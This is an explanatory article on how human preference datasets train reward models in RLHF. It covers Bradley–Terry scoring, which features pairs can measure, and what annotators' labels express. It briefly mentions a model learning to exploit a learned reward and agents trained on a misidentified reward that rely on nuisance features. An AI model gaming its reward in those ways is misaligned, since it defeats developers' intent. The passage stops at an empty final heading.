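# Measurable and expressed preferences in human feedback data

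## How a preference dataset is made and what a reward model learns from it

Developers of language models use human feedback to teach a model which answers people prefer. Much of this feedback consists of comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as preferred. A preference dataset is a collection of these prompts, responses and marks. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers train one model to predict the marks and then use its predictions to train another.

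*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reprints a comparison from a public dataset called Community Alignment. A beginner asked for help building a website from scratch. The annotator preferred a response that began with the site's purpose, content and audience over one that began with the environmental impact of an online presence and recommended a hosting service that runs on renewable energy.

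These two responses differ in at least two ways. Only one raises sustainability, and one goes more or less straight to the task while the other puts a different concern first. A label on this pair could reflect a preference about either difference. It can't show whether the annotator prefers English to Spanish, or an answer to a refusal, since both responses are in English and neither is a refusal. The label is a single bit that records that the first response won, not why. The annotator may dislike environmental advice, or may just have wanted help with a website. Movva and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, because sustainability had little to do with the request.

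### Prompt, responses, label

Collection runs in a fixed order. Somebody writes a prompt, something produces candidate responses to it, and somebody chooses between them. Movva and colleagues write the probability of ending up with a particular prompt p, responses rA and rB, and label y as a product of three factors:

Pr(p, rA, rB, y) = Pr(p) · Pr(rA, rB | p) · Pr(y | rA, rB, p)

The first factor, Pr(p), is the prompt distribution, which describes what requests the dataset contains and how often each appears. Annotators often write the prompts themselves, so the instructions they receive strongly affect this distribution.

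Pr(rA, rB | p) is the response distribution, the probability that the collection procedure produces a particular pair of responses to a given prompt. Language models usually write the responses, so the distribution depends on which models are used, their sampling temperature (which controls how random their word choices are), and any instruction to make the responses differ.

The last factor, Pr(y | rA, rB, p), is the label distribution, which is the probability of the label y given the prompt and the pair of responses. The label is 1 if the annotator prefers rA and 0 if they prefer rB. It has a probability because two annotators can choose differently for the same pair.

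The formula is an instance of the chain rule of probability, which holds for any four random quantities. It is useful because each factor matches a separate decision by whoever builds the dataset. If a developer keeps the prompts and the annotators but uses new models to write the responses, only the second factor changes. If the developer gives the same pairs to a different group of annotators, only the third changes.

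Real datasets are somewhat messier than the formula. In PRISM, another public dataset, annotators rank four responses at each turn of a conversation, and Movva and colleagues keep only the top-ranked and bottom-ranked responses as a labelled pair and treat the rest as ties. Later prompts in a conversation also depend on earlier responses, so the samples are not independent. Movva and colleagues state the formula for independent pairs and note that it extends to both complications. They also swap rA and rB at random before any analysis, so that a response's position in the pair carries no information about the label.

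### From comparisons to scores

A reward model learns from comparisons to score a single response. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the developer usually takes a language model, often one that already follows instructions, and adds a small layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response together. The developer then trains the model using a rule that connects those numbers to the labels.

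The most common rule is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every item has some positive strength, and that an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the total. A response of strength 3 against a response of strength 1 wins three times in four. If each strength is written as e raised to the power of a score s, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(sA − sB), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

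The function σ is the logistic function. It climbs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two scores are equal. For each labelled pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator in fact made:

loss = −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected))

Minimising the average of this loss over the dataset means looking for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. Lambert reports that developers usually make only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

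The website pair will do as an example. The scores below are invented, and the logarithms are natural ones.

| Score of chosen response | Score of rejected response | Difference | Predicted chance of the actual choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 11.5 | 10.5 | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.269 | 1.313 |

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. Compared with equal scores, a one-point lead for the chosen response cuts the loss by more than half, and a one-point lead for the rejected response nearly doubles it. Adding ten points to both scores, as in the third row, has no effect.

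A reward model's score can contain an arbitrary amount that depends only on the prompt, and preference labels cannot correct it. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an account of how a team at Amazon trained an open model, reports the scores one reward model gave to responses in several preference datasets. In HH-RLHF, preferred responses averaged −4.23 and rejected ones −8.41. In a dataset of votes from the website LMArena, the averages were 17.06 and 12.08. The rejected LMArena responses outscored the preferred HH-RLHF responses by about 16 points, but Chang and colleagues warn against ranking the datasets on these figures, because Bradley–Terry scores have no shared zero across datasets. Only the gap between preferred and rejected responses within each dataset is meaningful.

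### Why shared features leave no trace

The same cancellation applies to features of the responses. Imagine a toy reward model whose score is a weighted sum of three features, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent: the response opens with the purpose of the site, it raises sustainability, it is in English. For the website pair, the score difference is

w(purpose) · (1 − 0) + w(sustainability) · (0 − 1) + w(English) · (1 − 1)

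The last term is zero whatever the English weight is. Gradient descent shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to how much the two responses differ in that feature. If all three weights start at zero and the step size is 1, a single step raises the purpose weight to 0.5 and lowers the sustainability weight to −0.5. The chosen response now scores 0.5 and the rejected one −0.5, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313. The English weight stays at zero, and it would stay there after ten thousand more pairs if both responses in each pair were in English.

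A real reward model is a large network rather than a sum of three terms, and it will certainly score an English response and a Spanish one differently. But none of these training pairs compares the two languages, so no label could have corrected that difference. It must come from the text the network was trained on before it became a reward model, or from the way it generalises from features that did vary.

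The toy model's second limitation is that it can't separate the effects of features that change together. Purpose and sustainability both change in this pair, so the model splits the credit equally between them. Only further pairs in which one changes and the other doesn't could separate their effects.

### Where developers use preference labels in 2026

RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, and for a while the term was nearly synonymous with post-training, the work that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert divides post-training into three parts. Instruction tuning teaches the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning, where RLHF dominates, deals largely with style and with qualities that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards covers tasks where the developer can check answers, and it has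 seen most of the recent innovation. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the preference pairs, with methods such as direct preference optimization. Lambert describes that method as solving the same optimisation problem as RLHF, so the contents of the pairs matter just as much.

*Rufus-Air* illustrates how indirectly human labels can now be used. Its training recipe has eight stages, and RLHF comes last because a model can learn to exploit a learned reward and the team wanted to keep that exposure short. Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human annotation. For RLHF, they used an existing open reward model and 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, but not that dataset's responses or labels. The final model was therefore still shaped by what the reward model had learned from earlier comparisons. On a benchmark of open-ended prompts judged by a language model, the RLHF stage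 raised the win rate in creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%.

*RRC* (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer3, a set of 40,500 labelled comparisons. The models that output only a score learned from the annotators' choices alone, while those that write out a judgement also learned from the annotators' written comments. Other methods replace comparisons with explicit criteria. *Rubricon* (2026) describes post-training in which the reward comes from automatically written rubrics, and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) defines a reward for open-ended prompts that requires no preference annotations.

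Preference labels make up a smaller share of post-training than they did in 2023, but developers still rely on them where no program can check the answer. It is harder to judge how much new human labelling goes into the largest closed models. Chang and colleagues complain that developers disclose too little about their recipes, and one open recipe is weak evidence about the others. People also use preference labels to rank finished models, as LMArena does with its users' votes.

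### Measurable and expressed preferences

The first version of *What's In My Human Feedback?*, which Movva, Milli and colleagues posted in October 2025, used both terms. A measurable preference is a feature that differs between the two responses in a pair, so the labels could be used to test whether annotators like it. An expressed preference is a feature whose presence in one response predicts which response the annotators chose.

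Of the three factors, only the prompts and responses determine which preferences are measurable, so a developer can inspect these before paying for any labels. Expressed preferences also depend on the labels. According to Movva and colleagues, the closest earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, looks for principles that explain annotators' choices but does not examine what choices the responses offered them.

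They applied the distinction to seven public datasets, which came about in quite different ways:

- **LMArena**, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where members of the public compare responses from anonymous models head to head and vote for one.
- **Community Alignment** has annotators who started conversations guided by their own values. A single language model wrote four candidates for each prompt, under an instruction to make their values diverse.
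- **HH-RLHF**, which Bai and colleagues released in 2022 for training a "helpful and harmless" assistant, holds annotators' choices between responses that a language model produced at high temperature.
- **PRISM** gave annotators the same instruction as Community Alignment, but the responses came from 21 different language models, sampled independently and at high temperature.
- **Reddit**, drawn from the Stanford Human Preferences collection, has comments by forum users as its responses and upvotes as its labels. Movva and colleagues kept a pair only if the preferred comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as its rival.
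- **PKU-SafeRLHF** collects human preferences for safety training. Movva and colleagues used a version that merges several attributes into one choice per pair.
- **Tulu 3** is a mixture built for post-training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It combines responses from the model in training with responses from other models.

Before their analysis, Movva and colleagues removed non-English prompts and questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding, where correctness might outweigh every other reason for a choice. Their findings are therefore about open-ended conversation in English.

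## What the response pairs make it possible to measure

Measurable preferences are the features that differ within response pairs. Movva and colleagues use secular and traditional values as an example. Labels can show which kind of response annotators prefer only if some pairs, say 300 out of 1,000, contain one secular and one traditional response, and only the labels on those pairs can show it.

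The term "measurable preference" is slightly misleading, because a preference can be measurable even if nobody has it. Annotators might favour the secular response in those 300 pairs, favour the traditional one, or split evenly, and the feature would be measurable in every case. The responses determine which preferences can be measured, but the labels are needed to find out which way annotators lean, if at all. Movva and colleagues write of preferences that are "measurable from the response distribution alone", which a reader could misread as meaning that the responses are enough to work out what people want.

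Movva and colleagues leave tied pairs out when they estimate what annotators prefer, because a tied pair has no winner. They keep tied pairs when they look for measurable preferences, because two responses can differ in formatting or tone even if nobody chose between them.

### The same limit in economics

Economists met this limit long before anyone trained a reward model. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring consumers' preferences from their choices, an approach that became known as revealed preference theory. According to lecture notes by the economist Alan Isaac, Samuelson hoped to free the theory of consumer behaviour "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" and base it on observed choices. In the simplest version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, X counts as at least as good as Y if and only if the person chooses X from some set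 of options that also contains Y.

A choice is evidence only about the options on offer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) apply this point to preference datasets in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. In their example, someone who wants a mamey but can choose only between an apple and a banana has no way to record that preference. They also find that the responses in existing datasets vary too little in the values they reflect. While a shopper's options depend on prices and income, an annotator's depend on the developer, who can change them.

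Revealed preference theory lets us rank every pair of alternatives if we observe a choice from every possible set of them. Preference datasets contain far fewer choices than that. Most pairs get one label from one person, and a language model could have written countless other responses to the same prompt.

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) give a condition for recovering scores from labels when every response has its own separate score. The labels can fix the relative scores of all the responses only if comparisons link every pair of responses, directly or through a chain of other responses. In a typical preference dataset, annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so no chain links responses to different prompts. If every response had a separate score, we could not learn from the labels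 how responses to different prompts compare, or how any response compares with one that nobody has written yet.

Features connect response pairs from different prompts. If a list in a recipe and a list in a travel plan count as the same feature, then labels on one are evidence about the other. Similarly, according to the encyclopedia's entry, some economists identify partial preferences, which concern one aspect of an option, with preferences over the properties of goods.

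Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out what this move requires. They assume that a person's reward for a response depends on the text only through a limited set of latent features. The dataset then has to satisfy a condition they call latent positivity, under which every combination of feature values across the prompt and both responses has some chance of appearing. This is weaker than requiring the dataset to contain every possible pair of texts. If latent positivity holds, along with some standard assumptions about how the labels arise, the average choice among observed pairs with a given combination of feature values predicts the choice for an unseen pair with the same combination.

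### Measurability as a matter of degree

Latent positivity either holds or fails, but a developer will usually also want to know how precisely the labels can measure a preference. A feature that differs in half the pairs and a feature that differs in only three pairs are both measurable by the definition, but the labels can measure a preference about the first more precisely.

We can write each pair as a vector z with one entry per feature. An entry is 1 if only response A has the feature, −1 if only B has it, and 0 if both or neither have it. With the preferred response as A, the vector for the website pair is (1, −1, 0) on the toy model's three features. If the reward is again a weighted sum, with weights w, the chance that A wins is σ(w · z).

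The next step is to multiply each vector by its own transpose and average the results over all n pairs:

Σ = (1/n) · (z₁z₁ᵀ + z₂z₂ᵀ + … + zₙzₙᵀ)

This is the covariance matrix of the feature differences if the average difference is zero, which holds in expectation when the order of the two responses is random. Each diagonal entry is the share of pairs in which a feature differs. Each off-diagonal entry shows whether two features tend to differ together and, if so, whether in the same direction.

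The matrix Σ determines which weights can be estimated from the labels. Changing the weights from w to w + v changes each pair's score difference by v · z, and the average square of that change over the dataset is vᵀΣv. If this average is zero, no pair's score difference changes, so both sets of weights predict the same probability for every label, and no labels on those pairs could be evidence for one set over the other. A feature's weight can therefore be estimated from the labels only if every such v leaves that weight unchanged.

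A feature that never differs between the responses in a pair fails this test, as English did in the toy model. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose feature values are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The responses have the same value for the first feature, so the covariance matrix has a 1 in the second diagonal entry and zeros everywhere else.

The covariance matrix also affects precision. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the set of weights that makes the observed labels most probable. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

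‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² )

Here ŵ is the estimate, w* is the true set of weights, d is the number of features and C is a constant. B is an assumed limit on the size of the weights, and L is a similar limit on the feature values. The double bars around a vector x stand for √(xᵀ(Σ + λI)x), a length that depends on the covariance matrix Σ, where I is the identity matrix. λ can be zero when Σ is invertible, meaning that every change to the weights would affect at least one pair.

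The left-hand side counts an error in a weight only to the extent that the pairs varied in the corresponding feature. With λ at zero and uncorrelated features, the bound on a single weight's error is the right-hand side divided by the square root of the share of pairs in which the feature differs. Using four times as many pairs would halve this bound, as would having the feature differ four times as often in the same number of pairs. For a feature that never differs, λ has to stay above zero. The labels provide no information about that feature's weight, and the bound on its error never falls below C times the assumed value B, however many pairs the developer adds.

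The remaining symbol, γ, equals 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)). It is a quarter when LB is zero and about 0.007 when LB is 5. The guarantee becomes much weaker if strong preferences are possible, because each comparison gives little information when the same response nearly always wins.

The proof assumes that the features are fixed and the reward is linear in them, as when a developer trains only the last layer of the reward model. Developers often train the earlier layers too, which changes the features, so the bound is a guide for real reward models but isn't guaranteed to hold.

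Zhu and colleagues show that a developer cannot safely assume a badly measured feature will get a weight near zero and do no harm. In their example with four possible responses, always picking the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average, however many comparisons are collected. This happens because noise in the estimated reward of a response that the data cover poorly can make that response look best. A pessimistic method marks such responses down, and its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

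### An example with 1,000 pairs

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled pairs. List formatting differs in 450 of them, sustainability in 130 and religious framing in none. The first two shares are realistic, though they come from different datasets. Movva and colleagues report a prevalence of 45% for Markdown-style formatting in LMArena and 13% for sustainability in Community Alignment.

Zhu and colleagues also show that, with many comparisons, the errors in the estimated weights approach a normal distribution. Its spread depends on the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the labels distinguish between different sets of weights. In the Bradley–Terry model, each pair adds p(1 − p)zzᵀ to the Fisher information, where p is the chance that response A wins and z is the difference between the two responses' features. Near even odds, p(1 − p) is about a quarter. If the features differ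 independently of each other, each pair in which a feature differs adds about a quarter to the information about that feature's weight, and the other pairs add nothing. With m informative pairs, the total is about m/4, so the standard error is about 2/√m.

| Feature | Pairs in which it differs | Standard error of its weight | 95% margin on the chance of winning, near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 450 | 0.09 | about ±5 points |
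| Sustainability | 130 | 0.18 | about ±9 points |
| Religious framing | 0 | no estimate | no estimate |

A feature with a true weight of 0.2 raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. If formatting and sustainability both had this weight, the developer would detect the effect of formatting slightly more than half the time and the effect of sustainability about a fifth of the time, at the usual 5% significance level. To measure sustainability as precisely as formatting, the developer would need 450 informative pairs, or about 3,460 pairs in total if 13% of pairs were still informative. No number of pairs would be enough for religious framing unless the developer changed how the responses are made.

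Whether a preference about a rare feature is measurable can depend on chance. If the collection procedure produces a religious contrast once in every 1,000 pairs on average, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 independent pairs will contain none. The preference then can't be measured from the dataset, although it is still measurable from the response distribution. If the sample contains one such pair, the rule gives a standard error of 2, which is too large to be useful, and the rule itself is unreliable with so few pairs.

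The rule underestimates the standard error when choices are lopsided. If the response with the list wins 90% of the time, each informative pair contributes 0.09 instead of 0.25, and the standard error for formatting rises from 0.09 to 0.16. This is rarely a problem, because the weight would be about 2.2 and its sign would still be clear.

The covariance matrix can also help a developer choose which pairs to collect next. Zhu and colleagues suggest picking the pair with the largest value of √(zᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z), where z is the difference between the two responses' features. The value is higher for differences that past comparisons cover poorly, and calculating it doesn't require labels. If λ is 0.01 and the off-diagonal entries of Σ are zero, a pair in this example that differs only in list formatting has a value of 1.5, compared with 2.7 for one that differs only in sustainability and 10 for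 one that differs only in religious framing. The next pair should therefore contrast a religious response with a non-religious one.

### Features that always occur together

The example assumed that features differ independently, but they often don't. Suppose that in all 130 pairs where one response brings up sustainability, that response also recommends spending more money, and that no other pairs differ in recommended spending. A simple count would list both features as measurable because both vary within pairs. But their entries in z are always equal, so only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. Weights of −0.6 and 0 fit the labels exactly as well as 0 and −0.6, or −0.3 and −0.3.

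We can estimate the sum of the two weights from the labels with a standard error of 0.18, just as if there were a single feature, but we can't estimate the difference between them. A trained model will still split the sum between the two weights somehow, but that split comes from the starting point of training or from a penalty on large weights. Strictly, the measurable preference in this dataset is for the combination "sustainable and expensive".

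Partial overlap is a smaller problem, but it still makes the separate weights harder to estimate. Suppose both features differ in the same 130 pairs, pointing the same way in 117 and opposite ways in 13. Their correlation is then 0.8. The standard error of each separate weight rises from 0.18 to 0.29, while the sum is nearly as precise as before, at 0.18. Only the 13 pairs in which the features point opposite ways provide information about how to divide the credit between them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note more generally that perfectly correlated features are impossible to disentangle, while strongly correlated ones need large amounts of data.

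Testing on held-out labels doesn't solve this problem. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) examines rewards learned from comparisons of trajectories, which are records of an agent's behaviour. A learned reward can do almost perfectly on held-out comparisons by relying on nuisance features, because these correlate with the features that matter in the held-out data too. The mistake shows up when an agent trains on the learned reward and behaves in ways that break the correlation. In the example above, a model that put the whole penalty on sustainability would give a lower score to a cheap and sustainable suggestion, although no annotator ever rejected one.

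### Features that vary between prompts but not within pairs

A dataset can be diverse overall but still be of little use for measuring preferences if the two responses in each pair are alike. Suppose English prompts always get two English responses and Spanish prompts always get two Spanish ones. The dataset would contain plenty of both languages, but the language entry of z would be zero in every pair. Anything that belongs to the prompt, such as its topic, also cancels out if it adds the same amount to both scores. A developer checking for variety therefore has to compare the responses within each pair.

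However, prompt features don't always cancel. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that these features rarely have a purely additive effect. In their example, the best length is shorter for a summary than for a piece of creative writing, so the value of a given degree of conciseness depends on the task.

Suppose conciseness is measured from 0 to 1, the ideal is 0.8 for summaries and 0.3 for creative writing, and the reward is −4 times the squared distance from the ideal. Response A has a conciseness of 0.8 and response B has 0.3. A's reward is one point higher than B's for summaries, where A wins 73% of the time, and one point lower for creative writing, where it wins 27% of the time. If half the prompts ask for each, A wins 50% overall, and conciseness appears not to matter if an analyst ignores the type of prompt.

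Both preferences are measurable here because conciseness differs within pairs for both tasks. The analyst only needs a separate conciseness weight for each task, though each weight then depends on fewer pairs. If 400 of the 450 formatting pairs in the earlier example came from requests for advice and 50 from requests for stories, the standard errors would be 0.10 for advice and 0.28 for stories.

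Some of these combinations may be missing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that questions about professional matters tend to draw formal responses. If a dataset has no informal responses to such questions, it can measure a preference about tone only for the other prompts. Applying the result to professional questions would be a guess that could not be checked against the dataset's labels.

### Differences annotators cannot notice

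Suppose that in each of 450 pairs, one response cites a real article and the other cites an invented one, and the annotators have no time to look the articles up. The responses differ in whether the citation is real, so this feature is measurable under the definition. The labels might yield a weight of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.09. Unlike the blank for religious framing, this is a measurement. It shows that invented citations had little or no effect on the choices, but it doesn't show that the annotators are happy to read them.

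A preference can be measurable even if annotators can't perceive the difference. Perception depends on who the annotators are, how much they know and how long they have, and nobody can determine these from the responses. If the definition required perception, developers could no longer apply it before labelling begins, which is its main advantage. It would also be hard to say where perception starts. Suppose one annotator in ten checks the citations and chooses the real one 90% of the time, while the rest choose at random. The response with the real citation then wins 54% of comparisons. The weight on having a real citation is about 0.16, which reflects both how often annotators notice the difference and how much they mind it.

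The interpretation of a weight near zero depends partly on what one thinks a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute about this. Some economists treat preferences as just patterns in choices, so for them an annotator who chooses at random between real and invented citations has no preference between them. Their opponents hold that preferences are states of mind, and point out that people seem to have preferences about things they could never choose between. The term "held preference", meaning what an annotator wants whether or not the labels record it, only makes sense on something like the second view. On that view, the annotator may well prefer real citations even though these comparisons don't elicit that preference.

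A difference that annotators don't notice can also get a weight if it tends to occur alongside one they do notice. If invented citations tend to come with a more confident tone, and annotators like confidence, they will more often choose the responses with invented citations, even though nobody noticed that the citations were invented.

### Differences missing from the analyst's list

The vector z contains only the features the analyst chose. Two responses of a few hundred words differ in more ways than any list could cover, and the labels may depend on differences that z leaves out. The analyst could sometimes have estimated a missing feature's weight from the same data by including it in z. If a missing feature affects the labels and tends to occur together with a listed one, the listed feature's estimated weight will partly reflect the missing feature's effect.

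Movva and colleagues give some idea of how much a list of features can miss. They automatically extracted 32 features from each dataset, used them to predict the labels, and compared the predictions with those of a reward model trained on the full text. They scored both by AUC, which measures how well a model ranks outcomes (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance. The figure was 93% for LMArena (an AUC of 0.700 against the reward model's 0.716) but only 30% for HH-RLHF (0.587 against 0.789).

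They suggest that the gap may partly reflect whether a response correctly answers its prompt, since their features describe only the responses. Some of the gap could also come from the reward model combining features in ways that a weighted sum can't. The comparison can only reveal missing features that affected the labels. If annotators ignored a difference between responses, including it would improve neither prediction, so the comparison wouldn't show that it was missing from the list.

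The length of the list is also partly the analyst's choice. For Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues got 24 distinct features when they asked for 32, and 72 when they asked for 128. Across the seven datasets, the longer lists didn't predict the labels any better.

A feature's absence from such a list is therefore weak evidence that the responses never differ in it. A developer who cares about religious framing would do better to check for it directly, by having a person or a language model mark which response in each pair has more of it. Even then, finding no such contrast in 1,000 randomly chosen pairs rules out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about 0.3%. A dataset of 200,000 pairs could still contain nearly 600 informative ones.

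## What the annotators' labels express

The simplest way to find out which features predict the annotators' choices, and are therefore expressed preferences, is to count how often the response with each feature wins. But that count also picks up whatever else differs between the responses, most obviously their length. Movva and colleagues therefore fit a logistic regression for each feature that takes length into account:

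Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + βz + γx)

As before, y is 1 if the annotator preferred response A, but z is now how much more of a single feature A has than B. The variable x is A's word count minus B's.

The labels determine the other three numbers. If β is positive, annotators tended to choose the response with more of the feature, among pairs with the same difference in length. γ is the corresponding weight on length. The intercept α is any tendency to choose A when the responses have the same length and the same amount of the feature. It should be close to zero because the order of the responses is random.

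The length term can change the result completely. Suppose that in each of 200 pairs only one response has some feature, and that this response wins 130 times. It is 50 words longer than the other response in 160 pairs and 50 words shorter in the remaining 40, and annotators pick the longer response 75% of the time whatever else it contains. The response with the feature would then win 120 of the 160 pairs and 10 of the 40, or 130 in total. β would be zero because length would explain all 30 wins above the 100 expected by chance.

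Movva and colleagues treat the length control as optional, and report that without it, features resembling length show up as expressed preferences. Including it also has a drawback, because a feature such as "gives more detail" influences annotators partly by making a response longer, and the regression attributes that part of its effect to length.

Before fitting, they rescale z and x to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Raising z by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that A wins by e^β. On this scale, β depends on how often the two responses differ on the feature as well as on how strongly the feature sways the annotators. If the responses differ on it in 200 of 1,000 pairs and the response with the feature wins 65% of those, β is about 0.28. If they differ in 900 pairs and the response with the feature wins at the same rate, β is about 0.59.

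They count a feature as predictive only if its coefficient passes a significance test with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of features tested. Across the seven datasets, 98 of 160 features pass. Some pass with small effects. In Community Alignment, their largest dataset, 29 of 31 features pass, and at least four of those change the win rate by three points or less. In LMArena, only 7 of 22 pass, and at least three of those that fail have estimated effects of five points or more.

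### How to read a win-rate effect

Because β is hard to interpret, Movva and colleagues also report a win-rate effect. In a version of the 200-pair example where length plays no part, the response with the feature wins 130 times, or 65%. Since the order is random, A has the feature in about 100 pairs and B has it in the other 100. A wins 65% of the first group and 35% of the second, and the win-rate effect is the difference, +30 points.

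Their appendix defines it by replacing z with a variable D, which is 1 if A has more of the feature and 0 if B has more. Pairs where neither has more drop out. After refitting the regression with D, they average this difference over the pairs:

σ(α + β + γx) − σ(α + γx)

In the example α is −0.62 and β is 1.24, so the difference is σ(0.62) − σ(−0.62), or 0.65 − 0.35. (α is no longer near zero because D = 0 now means that B has the feature.)

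A win-rate effect compares how often a response wins when it has the feature and its rival lacks it with how often it wins when the rival has the feature and it doesn't. The share of wins with the feature is 50% plus half the effect. An effect of +30 therefore means a 65% share of wins, though it is easy to misread as a rise from 50% to 80%. One of the paper's captions, "win-rate is 15% higher with emojis", is easy to misread in the same way.

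| Dataset | Feature | Win-rate effect (points) | Approximate share of wins, at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Informative answer rather than a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 | 72% |
| LMArena | Markdown-style formatting | +19 | 60% |
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice rather than clarifying questions | +7 | 54% |
| LMArena | Refusal of the user's request | −31 | 35% |
| Community Alignment | Narrative prose rather than lists | −48 | 26% |

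With 200 pairs, the 95% margin of error on a 65% share of wins is about ±7 points. The margin on the win-rate effect is roughly twice as large, about ±13 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from +17 to +43.

Features can rank differently by win-rate effect than by β. In Community Alignment, direct and practical answers have a smaller win-rate effect than prose (+36 against −48), but a slightly larger coefficient in an analysis of individual annotators (0.39 against −0.37). This is probably largely because directness differs in 24% of pairs and prose in only 16%. The win-rate effect better describes pairs where the feature differs, while β also reflects how often it differs.

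### Prediction without causation

The regression controls only for length, so other properties that accompany a feature can still affect its coefficient. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot be sure if these features causally affect human preference". They checked whether LMArena users' tendency to vote against responses that avoid sexual content was simply a dislike of refusals. The effect persisted when they controlled for refusal and when they removed every pair containing an explicit refusal.

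They add that a model can learn a feature that didn't cause the annotators' choices, as happened with the nuisance features in the trajectory comparisons. The correlation is therefore what matters to a developer who wants to know what a reward model could learn from a dataset, but it isn't enough to predict what annotators would choose if the responses were different. In Community Alignment, for instance, the penalty on sustainability may reflect annotators' dislike of irrelevant responses.

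### Annotators who want different things

A pooled regression can't show whether annotators agree. A 65% share of wins could come from 100 annotators who each choose the response with the feature 65% of the time, or from 65 who always choose it and 35 who never do. Telling these cases apart requires many labels from the same people. Community Alignment includes such labels and records which annotator gave each one.

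Movva and colleagues use these records to give each annotator a a separate slope for each feature:

Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + βₐz + γx), where βₐ comes from a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ

The mean β is the annotators' overall preference, and τ is how much individual annotators vary around it. The researchers first fit a regression for each annotator and then pool the results, because the individual slopes are noisy. With 200 labels, one annotator's slope still has a standard error of about 0.14, so the estimated slopes would vary even if everyone had identical tastes. The pooled model estimates how much variation remains after removing this noise.

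Annotators differ most in whether they prefer prose or lists. The mean slope for prose is −0.37, the most negative in the dataset, but the standard deviation is 0.42, nearly twice that of any other feature. An annotator one standard deviation below the mean has a slope of −0.79, a strong preference for lists, and an annotator one standard deviation above it has a slope of 0.05, which is near indifference. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose.

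The last column below applies the normal distribution to their rounded figures, which is why it gives 19% for prose.

| Feature in Community Alignment | Mean slope | Spread (τ) | Share of annotators leaning the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose rather than a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
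| Direct, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| No discussion of food | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

The row on food shows why the share shouldn't be read alone. Annotators split 61 to 39, but most slopes lie within a tenth of zero, so hardly any of them care. A dataset with a mean of 0.02 and a spread of 0.42 would be full of strong and opposed opinions, but its pooled regression would look almost the same.

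The estimates of spread seem fairly stable. When Movva and colleagues split the annotators in half and estimated τ for each half, the order of the features was similar, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Learning an individual's slope for prose from 16 conversations also improved predictions of that person's other choices, though only by about 1.1% in AUC.

Annotators' preferences about prose and lists differ significantly by age, education and gender, and their preferences about sustainability differ by country and politics. The published tests give p-values for these differences, so they show that the groups differ but not by how much.

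### Labels without a preference behind them

An expressed preference is a fact about labels, so it would exist even if the annotators had no opinions, as long as something made their choices predictable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this possibility deserves much more attention, because researchers debate how to combine annotators' preferences without first checking that the answers are preferences. They distinguish three ways in which an answer can fail to be one.

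A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers. One explanation is that respondents would rather answer than seem uncooperative or ignorant.

A constructed preference is a judgement that someone forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. People may choose option A over option B but then rate B higher, or react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality". A measurement artefact comes from the task itself, as when an annotator misreads a response or misunderstands the scale.

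Random answers pull a feature's coefficient towards zero, as with the invented citations. If half of all labels are coin flips and the response with the feature wins 80% of the rest, it wins 65% overall, which is the +30 from the earlier example. A mild preference shared by everyone gives the same figure. Constructed preferences and artefacts can be more misleading, because they can produce a coefficient where nobody holds a lasting preference. For example, if the page layout draws attention to headings, annotators may consistently reward headings they would not otherwise care about.

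### Repeated ratings in PRISM

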